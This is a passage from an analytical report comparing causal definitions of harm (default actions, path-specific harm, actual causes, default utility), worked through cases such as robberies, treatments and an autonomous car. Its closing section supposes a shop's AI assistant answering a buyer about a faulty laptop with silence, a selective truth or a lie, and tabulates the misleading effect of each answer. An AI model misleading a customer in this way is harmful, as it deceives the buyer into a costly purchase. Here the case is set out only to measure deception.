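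They also show that trials can fully determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if it is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for the outcome under each option. The harm penalty isn't additive, because it depends on the combination of dying under one option and living under another.

More fundamentally, Dawid and Senn argue that it may make no sense to say what would have happened to a particular patient under a treatment they never received. They think such claims would require a fully deterministic universe, and that even then we would rarely have enough information to use them. This is a strong argument when the task is choosing treatments, because doctors can compare the likely results of their options without such claims. But it leaves no way to answer a family who asks whether treatment 2 killed someone who would otherwise have lived. Recovery rates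 alone can't answer that question, but in the three-trait model the answer is yes for half of the patients who die of the allergy.

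## What is held fixed in the comparison: actual causes and causal paths

The other half of the patients who die of an allergy to treatment 2 would have died of the disease anyway. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 did them no harm, even though it killed them. This result depends both on the default action and on letting the disease run its course when we imagine the patient untreated. In fact, the disease never ran its course, because the allergy killed the patient first. A definition of harm therefore has to specify which other events change along with the action and which stay as they were.

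### When a backup would have done the same

The case of Suzy, Billy and the window is an example of *preemption*, in which one cause produces an outcome before a backup can. In another standard example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Richens and colleagues model this with three variables. $A$ is 1 if Alice robs Bob, $E$ is 1 if Eve does, and $B$ is 1 if Bob still has his clubs, which is also his utility. The equations are

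$$E = 1-A,\qquad B=(1-A)(1-E).$$

Alice robs Bob, so Eve doesn't, and Bob has a utility of 0. If Alice takes the default action of leaving him alone, Eve robs him instead ($E = 1$) and his utility is still 0. The counterfactual harm is therefore zero, even though Alice obviously harmed him. Choosing another default can't help, because leaving Bob alone is Alice's only alternative in this model.

Beckers and colleagues describe a military version in which a drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One is full of refugees, and the other belongs to rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would all have died anyway, so by the but-for test the bombing did them no harm.

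### Actual causes

Definitions of actual cause deal with preemption by holding some of the facts fixed. Halpern and Pearl's definition exists in three versions, which Halpern and Pass list as original, updated and modified. Beckers and colleagues use the modified version and state it as a contrast, much as Schaffer recommends for causal claims in general. In a given setting, $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ is an *actual cause* of the outcome $O = o$ rather than $O = o'$ if three conditions hold:

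- **AC1.** $X = x$ and $O = o$ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set $W$ of other variables such that, if $X$ had been $x'$ and the variables in $W$ had kept their actual values, the outcome would have been $o'$.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions.

The set $W$ is the *contingency*. If it is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. $W$ can contain any variables, but they must keep their actual values.

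AC3 matters when a cause consists of several events. Suppose Alice and Eve grab Bob's clubs at the same moment, and neither is responding to the other. If only one of them had held back, Bob would still have lost his clubs, whatever else we hold fixed. If both had held back, he would have kept them. The two robberies together are therefore an actual cause, and each is only part of it. AC3 stops us from adding irrelevant events to the pair, such as Bob's having worn a hat (own calculation).

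Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive. The model needs a variable for each way of dying. $H$ is 1 if he has a heart attack, $C$ is 1 if the cannonball hits him, $S$ is 1 if his heart stops, $K$ is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and $D$ is 1 if he dies. The equations are

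$$S=H,\qquad K=C(1-S),\qquad D=\max(S,K).$$

| | $H$ | $S$ | $K$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, with $K$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why the heart attack fails the but-for test. In the third row, the contingency holds $K$ at 0, its actual value, because the cannonball hit a man who was already dead. Batman then lives without the heart attack, so the heart attack was an actual cause of his death. The cannonball was not an actual cause, because his heart would still have stopped without it, and no contingency changes that (own calculation).

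This verdict depends on including $S$ and $K$ in the model. If the model has only $H$, $C$ and $D$, and Batman dies if either $H$ or $C$ is 1, the heart attack and the cannonball play identical roles. Each is then only part of a joint cause, like the two robbers who strike at once (own calculation). Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that a proper dispute requires an explicit model.

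The third row of the table also describes something that couldn't happen under the model's own equations, since a lethal cannonball hits a living man and doesn't kill him. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, points out that researchers have argued at length about how to ignore a backup process, but hardly ever about why we should care what happens when we do. His answer is that we are rarely certain of a causal model, so we should also consider simpler models, with some of the arrows removed, that could still be right. In his version of the Billy and Suzy case, Suzy's throw is an actual cause because, once the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle is removed, the bottle might have survived without her throw. This gives a reason to consider the contingency, but it makes the verdict depend on doubts about the model that someone who watched the whole event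 may not have.

Checking AC2 can also take a lot of computation. In a model with 15 variables, a single candidate cause of a single outcome has 8,192 possible contingencies (own calculation). *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. It works backwards from the outcomes that didn't occur, and in tests on random models with yes-or-no variables it was practical for up to about 15 variables. Richens and colleagues object that this kind of search rules out most machine-learning applications, where actions and outcomes can be continuous. Beckers and colleagues expect many questions about harm to need only a few variables.

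### Harm along chosen paths

Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently. They keep the default action and restrict the causal routes by which changing the action can affect the outcome. Let $g$ be the set of arrows we want to include. The *path-specific harm* is

$$h_g(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\big(Y^{g}_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y\big)\,\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\big).$$

This is the earlier formula for counterfactual harm with one change. To find $Y^{g}_{\bar a}$, the outcome under the default action, we recompute each variable using the new values of the causes that reach it through arrows in $g$ and the actual values of its other causes. Path-specific objectives in training also remove a causal path, but they do so to change what an agent learns, while here we want to measure what an action did.

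In the robbery, we leave out the arrow from Alice's action to Eve's. Eve then behaves as she did when Alice robbed Bob, so $E$ stays at 0. Under the default action, $A$ is also 0, so Bob keeps his clubs and his utility is 1 instead of 0. The harm is therefore 1.

Richens and colleagues call this the *direct harm*, because it includes only the arrow from Alice's action to Bob's clubs. The *indirect harm* includes only the route through Eve. The *total harm* includes every route and equals ordinary counterfactual harm. Here the direct harm is 1 and the other two are 0 (own calculation), so the total isn't the sum of the direct and indirect harms.

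The relation between harm and expected utility in Theorem 1 also fails when the paths are restricted. Bob's utility is the same whether or not Alice robs him, so total benefit minus total harm is 0, as the theorem requires. Direct benefit minus direct harm, however, is −1 (own calculation). A designer who penalizes direct harm therefore cannot treat harm and benefit as the two parts of a difference in utility.

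The choice makes a large difference in the example of the two treatments. The allergy can kill a patient who would have died of the disease only by acting first. Beckers and colleagues therefore count treatment 2 as the cause of every death from the allergy and put its harm at 0.2 rather than 0.1. Path-specific harm can also give 0.2 if the model has a variable for death from the disease and we leave out the path through it. With no treatment as the default, an agent that penalized this direct harm would treat nobody rather than use treatment 2 if its harm aversion was above 1.5. With total harm, the threshold was 3 (own calculation).

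### The lesser thief and the merciful shooter

Two further cases from Richens and colleagues have identical equations. In the first, Bob has \$2, and Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a better thief, is about to steal both dollars. Alice steals \$1 first. Bob realises that someone has robbed him, so Eve can no longer rob him too. In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve but has a clear shot at Bob, and she kills him painlessly.

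Let $E$ be 1 if Eve is present, $A$ be 1 if Alice acts, and $F$ be 1 if Eve carries out her plan. Bob's utility $Y$ is 2 if neither woman does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if Eve does. In slightly simplified form, the equations for both cases are

$$A=E,\qquad F=E(1-A),\qquad Y=A+2(1-A)(1-F).$$

Alice acts, so Bob gets 1. If she hadn't acted and Eve were free to respond, he would have got 0, so the total harm is 0. If we leave out the arrow from Alice's action to Eve's, Eve still does nothing when Alice doesn't act, so Bob would have got 2 and the direct harm is 1.

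Richens and colleagues think that the thief harmed Bob but that the shooter, in the morally relevant sense, did not. They therefore use direct harm for the thief and total harm for the shooter. They argue that the shooter fired precisely because of the effect on what Eve would do, so that effect should count, whereas the thief's act harmed Bob whatever Eve would have done. They also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see harm when someone caused it directly than when it was a side effect.

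The justification for the shooter depends on why Alice acted, which the equations don't include. If the thief had taken \$1 to save Bob from losing \$2, many people would probably judge her as they judge the shooter. On this approach, the paths depend on the agent's intention, which can depend on another baseline under the definitions of intention described earlier.

An automated agent acting on Bob's behalf couldn't treat the two cases differently if its designers had fixed the paths in advance. If it penalized total harm, it would both take the dollar and fire the shot. If it penalized direct harm and its harm aversion was above 1, it would do neither (own calculation).

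Actual causation treats the cases alike too. With Eve's inaction held fixed, Bob would have got 2 if Alice hadn't acted, so her action is an actual cause of his getting 1 rather than 2, whether she steals or shoots (own calculation). In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues object that the distinction Richens and colleagues want is really about morality. Forest fires harm people, but nobody thinks they do wrong, so Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral and leave blame for a separate theory. It is ordinary to say that Alice harmed Bob to spare him something worse. Richens and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that shooting someone is arguably harmful in itself.

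### The drowning soldier

If one suitable contingency is enough to make an action a cause, too many actions may qualify as causes. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a soldier who is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. The officer has a responsibility to help if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

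A rescue attempt would have failed because the first sharpshooter would have fired. But in the model, whether the soldier survives depends on which sharpshooters we allow to respond (own calculation).

| First sharpshooter | Second sharpshooter | Result of a rescue attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Responds and fires | Responds and doesn't fire | Soldier dies |
| Held at not firing | Held at firing | Soldier dies |
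| Responds and fires | Held at firing | Soldier dies |
| Held at not firing | Responds and doesn't fire | Soldier lives |

AC2 requires only one contingency that satisfies it, and the last row is one, so the officer's decision counts as an actual cause of the death. The total harm (first row) and the direct harm (second row) are both zero. Richens and colleagues compare using actual causes to calculating the harm for every possible set of paths and keeping the highest figure. They conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

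Their published equations also have the odd result that the officer's decision is an actual cause of the death, while the shot that killed the soldier is not. In the model, the soldier lives only if the officer attempts a rescue and neither sharpshooter fires. If the second sharpshooter hadn't fired, the soldier would still have drowned, and no contingency prevents this. As with Batman, the model needs separate variables for the ways of dying. If we add one for being shot and one for drowning, and hold fixed that the soldier didn't drown, the shot becomes an actual cause. But the officer's decision is still one too (own calculation), so the objection still applies.

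Beckers and colleagues accept a similar result in their own example. Someone has to choose which of two children will live, and chooses the first. Choosing the second would have been equally bad and, as with the officer, no available option would have saved both. But if we hold fixed that the first child lives and change the choice to the second, both children live. The choice is therefore an actual cause of one child dying rather than neither, and they count the choice as harmful.

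Their reply to the drowning soldier uses a simpler example. Two soldiers are waiting for an officer to tell them whether to shoot someone, but one is an enemy spy who will do the opposite of what the officer says. One of them will shoot the victim whatever the order, so the officer's choice works like a railway switch between two tracks that lead to the same place. Either choice counts as an actual cause of the death, because we can hold fixed that the soldier who didn't shoot still doesn't shoot (own calculation). This seems right if the officer gives the order to shoot, but much less plausible if he doesn't.

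Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that actual causation isn't a fully solved problem. Some cases have the same structure but different intuitive verdicts, and they say a common remedy is to add norms to the analysis, such as the moral difference between ordering a killing and not ordering one. They set the difficulty aside because it affects causation in general. It is still serious for a definition of harm that relies on actual causes, and it's unclear that norms would help with the drowning soldier, whose officer failed to do something he would normally have had a duty to attempt. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal mathematical definition of actual causality elusive and reports that some researchers have argued for using several definitions instead.

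### Who chooses the paths

Beckers and colleagues object to path-specific harm mainly because Richens and colleagues have no systematic way of choosing the paths. In the preemption cases, a suitable choice of paths has the same effect as holding variables fixed under AC2, so the two methods agree. But a modeller who is free to choose the paths can also "tailor the results obtained". Beckers and colleagues therefore want a principled method for choosing paths if they are to be used at all. They add that Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an agent's action caused harm, and have failed to do so if the answer varies with both the default action and the paths.

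Richens and colleagues reply that specifying the causal paths is part of posing the question. Medical researchers who estimate a treatment's effect have to say what they are comparing the treatment with and, if they want the effect along particular paths, which ones. The definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify either, and nobody considers this a fault. Similarly, "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until we say whether we mean the direct harm of her action or its overall harm.

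This is a good defence of path-specific harm as a measurement. A researcher can report both the direct and the total harm, label them, and let readers use whichever they need. But it also means the thief and shooter cases are no evidence for the definition, because Richens and colleagues chose the paths to fit the verdicts they already had. A fairer test applies one rule to every case. The table compares the verdicts of three such rules with the ones Richens and colleagues want (own calculation).

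| Case | Total harm | Direct harm, with other people's actions held fixed | Actual cause of the worse outcome? | Verdict that Richens and colleagues want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | Yes | Harm |
| The lesser thief | 0 | 1 | Yes | Harm |
| The merciful shooter | 0 | 1 | Yes | No harm |
| The officer on the bank | 0 | 0 | Yes | No harm |

No rule matches all four verdicts. Direct harm comes closest, differing only on the shooter. Under actual causation, the modeller doesn't have to choose a contingency, because it is enough that one works, but all four cases then count as causation. The modeller also still has to choose which variables to include, as Batman's cannonball showed.

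Direct harm is unsuitable as a general rule because it misses harm that an action causes through other agents' actions. Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out those paths when we want to know how harmful an action is in itself. But suppose that instead of robbing Bob, Alice tells Eve when his house will be empty, and Eve takes the clubs. If we hold Eve's action fixed, Bob loses his clubs whether or not Alice tips her off, so the direct harm is 0. The total harm is 1 (own calculation). The same problem arises with deception. A car dealer's misleading answer costs the buyer money only if the buyer acts on it, so if we held the buyer's decision fixed, we would never find the answer harmful.

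## Harm measured against a default utility

The definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2022 includes effects that run through other people's decisions. It also compares an action with every available alternative, so the modeller doesn't have to choose causal paths or a default action, only a default utility. Under this definition, anyone who ends up at or above that utility has not been harmed, even if they could have ended up better off.

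### Three conditions

Their models add three things to an ordinary causal model: a variable $O$ for the outcome, a utility $u$ for each possible outcome, and the default utility $d$. Suppose the event $X = x$ occurs and the outcome is $o$. The event *harms* a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The outcome is worse than the default: $u(o) < d$.
- **H2.** There is an alternative $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that $X = x$ rather than $x'$ is an actual cause of $o$ rather than $o'$.

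The event *strictly harms* the person if, for the same alternative, a third condition also holds:

- **H3.** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would have produced if we had held nothing else fixed.

H3 can make a difference because H2 relies on actual causes. The better outcome $o'$ may occur only if we hold some other variables at their actual values, and if we don't hold them fixed, the alternative might make things worse.

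H2 formalizes a definition by the philosopher Thomas Bontly. A case that Beckers and colleagues discuss shows why H2 considers every alternative. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and if he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both. Batman is better off than if both eyes had been sprayed, but he is harmed compared with being left alone, which the Joker could also have done.

Some other action would nearly always have been better for somebody, so comparing an action with every alternative could make every missed opportunity count as harm. H1 is meant to prevent this.

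### The golf clubs and the tip

Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Let $G$ be 1 if she gives them to him and 0 if not. Bob has the clubs if and only if she gives them, so $O = G$, and we let his utility equal $O$. Her decision is a but-for cause of his having no clubs, so H2 holds, and whether she harmed him depends only on H1. She has harmed him if his default utility is 1, but not if it is 0.

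Beckers and colleagues think 0 is the natural default, because nothing in the story entitles Bob to golf clubs. But a default of 1 is more plausible if Alice is a professional golfer, Bob is her caddie, and she has bought him clubs at the start of every season.

They compare this with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter, a case with the same equation and utilities. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is receiving a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner does not harm the waiter by leaving none.

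Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. On their view, people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are disagreeing about the default. They say the same of a dispute between a hospital and a family whose relative died because an AI system overlooked an operable brain tumour. Both sides accept that a human would probably have found the tumour, but the hospital says using the system was the best policy and only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. This dispute seems to be more about which alternatives belong in H2 than about how well the patient should have fared.

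Richens and colleagues showed with their golf shop example that a default action can handle the clubs and the tip equally well. The two approaches give different answers about the doctor whose standard prescription caused a very rare allergic reaction. The prescription did no harm if the default action is to follow the guidelines, but it did harm if the default utility is the patient's condition beforehand, because the patient is now worse off than before and would not have been without the medicine.

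### Why there has to be a better alternative

A simpler definition would drop H2's reference to a better outcome and say that an event does harm if it causes an outcome below the default. Beckers and colleagues reject this because the default may be unattainable. If the default is full health and surgery can provide only temporary relief, a successful operation still leaves the patient below the default, but it would be strange to call it harmful.

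In a second case, full health is possible. Barney has a painful disease. He can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He believes that A alone will cure him completely, so he takes only A. In fact, A alone cures him partially, both pills together would have cured him completely, and nothing would have helped without A. If he had skipped A, he would have taken B.

Let the outcome be 2 for a full cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for none, and let the default be a full cure. Taking pill A caused an outcome below the default, so the simpler definition counts it as harmful. But skipping A would have led to no cure, whether or not we hold his decision about B fixed, so no alternative to taking A was better. H2 therefore fails, and taking A did him no harm.

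The same model implies that leaving out pill B did harm him, since he would otherwise have recovered completely. If we replace the two decisions with a single variable for which pills he takes, "A only" becomes harmful too, because "both" is now one of its alternatives (own calculation). So the verdict on taking pill A depends on whether we treat it as a separate event.

### A car with two options, or three

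An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react, and the cars will collide in eight, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob complains that the car harmed him. He says if it had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury.

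Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. The default utility is 1. The manufacturer built the system to consider only two options in such cases, steering into the fence or doing nothing.

Bob's utility is 0.5, so H1 holds. For H2, we change the action to doing nothing but hold fixed the fact that Bob didn't hit the stationary car. He then escapes uninjured, so steering into the fence is an actual cause of his injury, and the car harmed him. But H3 fails, because without holding that fixed, doing nothing would have led to the collision. The harm therefore isn't strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

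Suppose the car has a third option, "alert the driver", and Bob is right about his driving. Alerting him would then have left him uninjured, without holding any variables fixed. All three conditions hold, so the car strictly harmed him.

The default is the same in both models, so choosing a default utility doesn't remove the need to choose alternatives. Beckers and colleagues think the model is useful because it shows that the disagreement is about whether alerting Bob was a real option and what he would have done. They don't try to settle who is right.

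In another rescue example, whether there was harm depends on both the alternative action and the default. Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the only alternative was leaving Betty to drown, the rescue did no harm. If Veronica could have pulled her out without the injury, the rescue did harm when the default is being safe and unhurt, but not when the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues find drowning a defensible default also, since presumably all that matters to someone in Betty's position is getting out alive.

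### Measuring the harm

The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* turns the definition into an amount. If $X = x$ rather than $x'$ is an actual cause of $o$ rather than $o'$, Beckers and colleagues define the harm relative to that comparison as

$$QH = \max\big(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o')) - u(o)\big).$$

The harm of the event is the largest value over all such alternatives and outcomes, or 0 if there are none. We therefore measure the shortfall from the default or from the best alternative outcome, whichever is lower. (Richens and colleagues misprint the formula, putting the subtraction inside the minimum.)

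In their example, Alice's restaurant bill is \$100 and the usual tip is 20 percent. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only \$5 in cash, the restaurant takes only cash tips, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves \$5, the waiter's utility is 0.05, which is below the default, but the harm is 0 because she could not have left more. If she leaves \$1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

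Suppose instead that she has \$30. Leaving all of it would be best for the waiter, but any tip of \$20 or more does no harm. A tip of \$1 now has a harm of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19 (own calculation), because she has enough money to reach the default. Unlike an agent that maximizes utility, an agent that minimizes harm can therefore stop once everyone has reached the default.

The formula leaves out H3, which Beckers and colleagues say rarely plays a role. They mention that a strict version could set the harm to 0 whenever H3 fails. The choice between the two versions matters for the autonomous car (own calculation).

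| Action | Bob's utility | Harm with two options | Strict harm with two options | Harm with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alert Bob | 1 | – | – | 0 |

With two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing are equally harmful, even though doing nothing leaves Bob much worse off. Steering is compared with an escape that could happen only if we hold fixed that there was no collision, while doing nothing is compared only with hitting the fence. If the fence injury were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would have a harm of 0.6 and doing nothing a harm of 0.4. A car that minimized harm would then drive into the stationary car (own calculation). The strict version avoids this, so a designer using the formula to choose actions should include H3.

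### Why 16 percent and 20 percent

Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default when they assess the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. They get harms of 16 and 20 percent, instead of 0 and 10 percent.

The figure for treatment 1 comes from comparing it with treatment 2 as well as with no treatment. Of every hundred patients who receive treatment 1, twenty die. Sixteen of them would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 is a but-for cause of their deaths. The other four are also allergic to treatment 2 and would have died whatever the doctor did.

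Twenty patients in a hundred also die under treatment 2. Ten of them would have lived with either treatment 1 or no treatment, and six more would have lived with treatment 1, which makes sixteen again. The remaining four are the same four as before, who would have died under any option, but treatment 2 killed them before the disease could. If we hold fixed that the disease didn't kill them, they would have lived without treatment, so treatment 2 is an actual cause of their deaths and the total is twenty. Under treatment 1, these four die of the disease, and Beckers and colleagues say nothing we can hold fixed would save them.

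The whole difference between the treatments therefore comes from four patients in a hundred whom no available choice could have saved. This seems a weak explanation of why doctors prefer treatment 1. A more natural explanation is the ten patients Richens and colleagues count, who would have lived if the doctor had not treated them.

The difference also depends on whether the model treats the allergic reaction as separate from the disease. Suppose treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone, and an allergic reaction then kills some of them. For the four patients who die of the disease under treatment 1, we can change the treatment while holding fixed that no allergic reaction killed them. They then survive, so treatment 1 becomes an actual cause of their deaths too. The table compares the results, which are our own calculations except for the published figures for treatments 1 and 2 in the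 first and third rows.

| Method | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action of no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Default utility of a cure, but-for causes only | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Default utility of a cure, actual causes | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The same, if treatment 2 always clears the disease | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the default is as high as the best possible outcome and only but-for causes count, the harm in each setting is the gap between what happened and the best that any option would have achieved. Of every 100 patients, 96 would survive under at least one option. Each treatment saves 80, so each falls short by 16. Minimizing harm is then the same as maximizing expected utility, so treatments with equal survival rates tie, as in the second row (own calculation).

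Lowering the default doesn't help here. A default halfway between death and a cure would halve every harm in the last three rows, and a default of death would make them all 0 (own calculation).

Richens and colleagues object that this definition compares each treatment with the best one for each patient. They accept that this might suit a doctor who knew in advance how every patient would respond. But medical researchers usually measure harm against a control group. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, researchers would call it less beneficial for those patients, not harmful. Under this definition, treatment 1 would have a harm of 0 if treatment 2 didn't exist (own calculation), so the invention of one drug can make another count as harmful.

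Considering all the options together avoids circular rankings. Sawant and Stensrud showed that comparing tuberculosis treatments in pairs can produce such a ranking. The default-utility formula can't, because it gives each option a single score for a given set of options. Suppose each of their six possible outcomes is worth 1 more than the next worst, the results of the treatments are independent, and only but-for causes count. With latent tuberculosis as the default, the expected harm is 0.43 for no treatment, 0.76 for weak antibiotics and 0.93 for strong ones. With a complete cure as the default, all three tie at 1.18 (own calculation).

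### Uncertain outcomes and many people

When the outcome is uncertain, the obvious measure is expected harm. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the expected harm is zero for medication and still 0.05 for surgery (own calculation; the paper's figures for the first default differ slightly but lead to the same choice). The lower default reflects the idea that we shouldn't risk a terrible outcome when a good enough one is certain.

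Expected harm doesn't always match people's preferences. For example, driving at 80 percent of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, but most people still prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow a weighting function that changes probabilities before averaging, so that a very small risk can count as zero. The function can also exaggerate small risks, as many Americans did when they drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This weighting describes how people react to risk, but it's less clear that a self-driving car should be designed to weigh risks the same way.

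The measure for a whole population adds up the harm to each person and imposes a penalty if the average harm to some group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. Someone has to list these groups in advance, and a group can be a single person.

They argue that a suitable default already avoids some of the problems of adding up utilities. A hospital could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, they say, taking his organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody.

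That works only if the five patients' default is dying of their illness. If their default is being alive, as they are now, each of them ends up worse off than the default, and Billy's organs would have prevented that. Leaving Billy alone then harms five people, while killing him harms one (own calculation). In the example of the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default for dying patients at being cured. They could reply that the treatments are available and Billy's organs aren't, but then the default includes a moral judgement about what the hospital may do.

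The 2026 version also allows separate defaults for harm and benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present costing between \$15 and \$20, a cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one in that range is neither.

### The reimbursed theft

Richens and colleagues argue that the default utility sometimes has to be implausibly high for the definition to count a harm. Suppose Bob has \$1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $K$ dollars, then Eve feels sorry for him and gives him $K$ dollars, so he ends up with \$1 again. The natural default is \$1, so H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

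To get a different answer, we have to raise the default. If we hold Eve's gift fixed and remove the theft, Bob has $1+K$ dollars. The harm is therefore $\max(0, \min(d, 1+K) - 1)$, which equals the amount stolen only if $d$ is at least $1+K$. If Alice steals \$100, Bob's default has to be at least \$101, and if she steals \$1,000, at least \$1,001. It's hard to see why the amount Bob can expect should depend on how much Alice steals.

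In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues reply that calling this theft harmful makes sense only if harm is a moral notion, close to blame, and they deny that it is. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* doesn't return to the case.

The reply isn't fully convincing, because the same problem arises without a thief. Suppose a hailstorm does \$100 of damage to Bob's car and a neighbour pays for the repair. Nobody blames the storm, but it still seems natural to say that it harmed Bob and the neighbour made up for it. A better answer might be to measure Bob's utility before Eve's gift. With the ordinary default of \$1, the theft then has a harm of $K$ (own calculation), but the modeller now has to choose when to measure the outcome.

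Richens and colleagues also have to choose between total and direct harm to get the answer they want. The total harm is 0, because Eve would have given Bob nothing if the theft had not happened. Only the direct harm, which excludes the path through Eve, equals $K$.

### The clubs that would have stopped a robber

In their other main counterexample, Alice again decides not to give Bob the golf clubs, and she has no obligation to. She doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob him, or that Eve wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Eve robs him.

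The robbery itself should count as harmful, so the default has to be above Bob's utility after it. The natural choice is his utility with no clubs and no robbery. But Bob would have been better off than this default if Alice had given him the clubs, so she counts as having harmed him too. If Bob's utility is 0 when robbed, 1 with neither clubs nor a robbery, and 2 with the clubs, the harm is $\min(1,2) - 0 = 1$ (own calculation). Richens and colleagues think she merely failed to benefit him. They use Alice keeping the clubs as the default action and get a harm of 0.

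In their 2024 paper, Beckers and colleagues accept the result. They argue that causing Bob to have no golf clubs is very different from causing him to be robbed, and that saying Alice caused the robbery doesn't mean she deserves any blame. They add that Richens and colleagues base the default action on Alice's obligations, which are the same whether or not there is a robber, so the Richens approach can't distinguish the two cases.

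This is consistent, but it makes harm very common. Anyone who could have kept Bob's utility from falling below the default and didn't has harmed him, so everyone who could have lent him a golf club that day and didn't harmed him by the same amount as Alice.

The same problem arises with the doctor who neglects a patient and the bystander who has no duty to help. Richens and colleagues gave them different default actions. A default utility describes how well the patient should have fared, so it is hard to justify changing it according to who failed to act. When both treatments are available and the default is a cure, leaving a patient untreated has a harm of 0.92 if the patient then dies, whether the doctor or the bystander does it (own calculation). That may be acceptable for a medical AI, since its job is to treat people. A general-purpose assistant that tried to minimize this kind of harm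 would have to consider every misfortune it could have prevented.

### The cost of computing harm

Deciding whether an event harmed someone is at least as hard as deciding whether it was an actual cause. We can turn any question about causes into one about harm by giving the outcome a utility of 0 if the effect occurs and 1 if it doesn't, and setting the default utility to 1. The event then harms the person exactly when it causes the effect. The 2026 paper proves that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete, and that calculating the amount of harm is also intractable in general. In the worst case, the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

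Beckers and colleagues have become slightly more cautious about the difficulty of computing harm. In 2022, they thought it unlikely to matter in practice because the models would be small. In 2024, they limited that claim to many applications and suggested that policymakers simplify larger models. In the 2026 version, they still expect no major obstacle. They add that symmetries may make large problems easier and that but-for causes often suffice, which makes the calculation much faster.

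Richens and colleagues' objection about continuous actions and outcomes applies even to their own simple model of drug doses. Restricting the definition to but-for causes would help but would lose the main advantage of using actual causes. The heart attack that killed Batman would no longer count as harming him, and treatments 1 and 2 would both have a harm of 16 percent.

Later work doesn't always use the default utility either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Beckers and colleagues as its example of a causal account of harm, but its own measure compares an AI's decision with a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome. That baseline is much closer to a default action than to a default utility.

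## A true but misleading answer judged against different baselines

The definitions of harm measure lost utility, but a person can hold a false belief without losing utility. We can apply the same formulas to false belief by replacing lost utility with the error in the person's belief. This combination and the calculations are this report's own, and the laptop example and its numbers are invented.

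### Four answers about a laptop

A shop is selling a used laptop with a faulty motherboard that makes it shut down when hot. A buyer asks the shop's AI assistant about the laptop's condition. The assistant can say nothing about it, disclose the fault, tell a selective truth ("it started up normally this morning") or lie ("our technicians found no faults"). The buyer's error is one minus the probability they then assign to a fault. The last three columns show how much error each answer adds compared with a default action.

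| Answer | Probability of a fault | Error | Added to silence | Added to disclosure | Added to the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Selective truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
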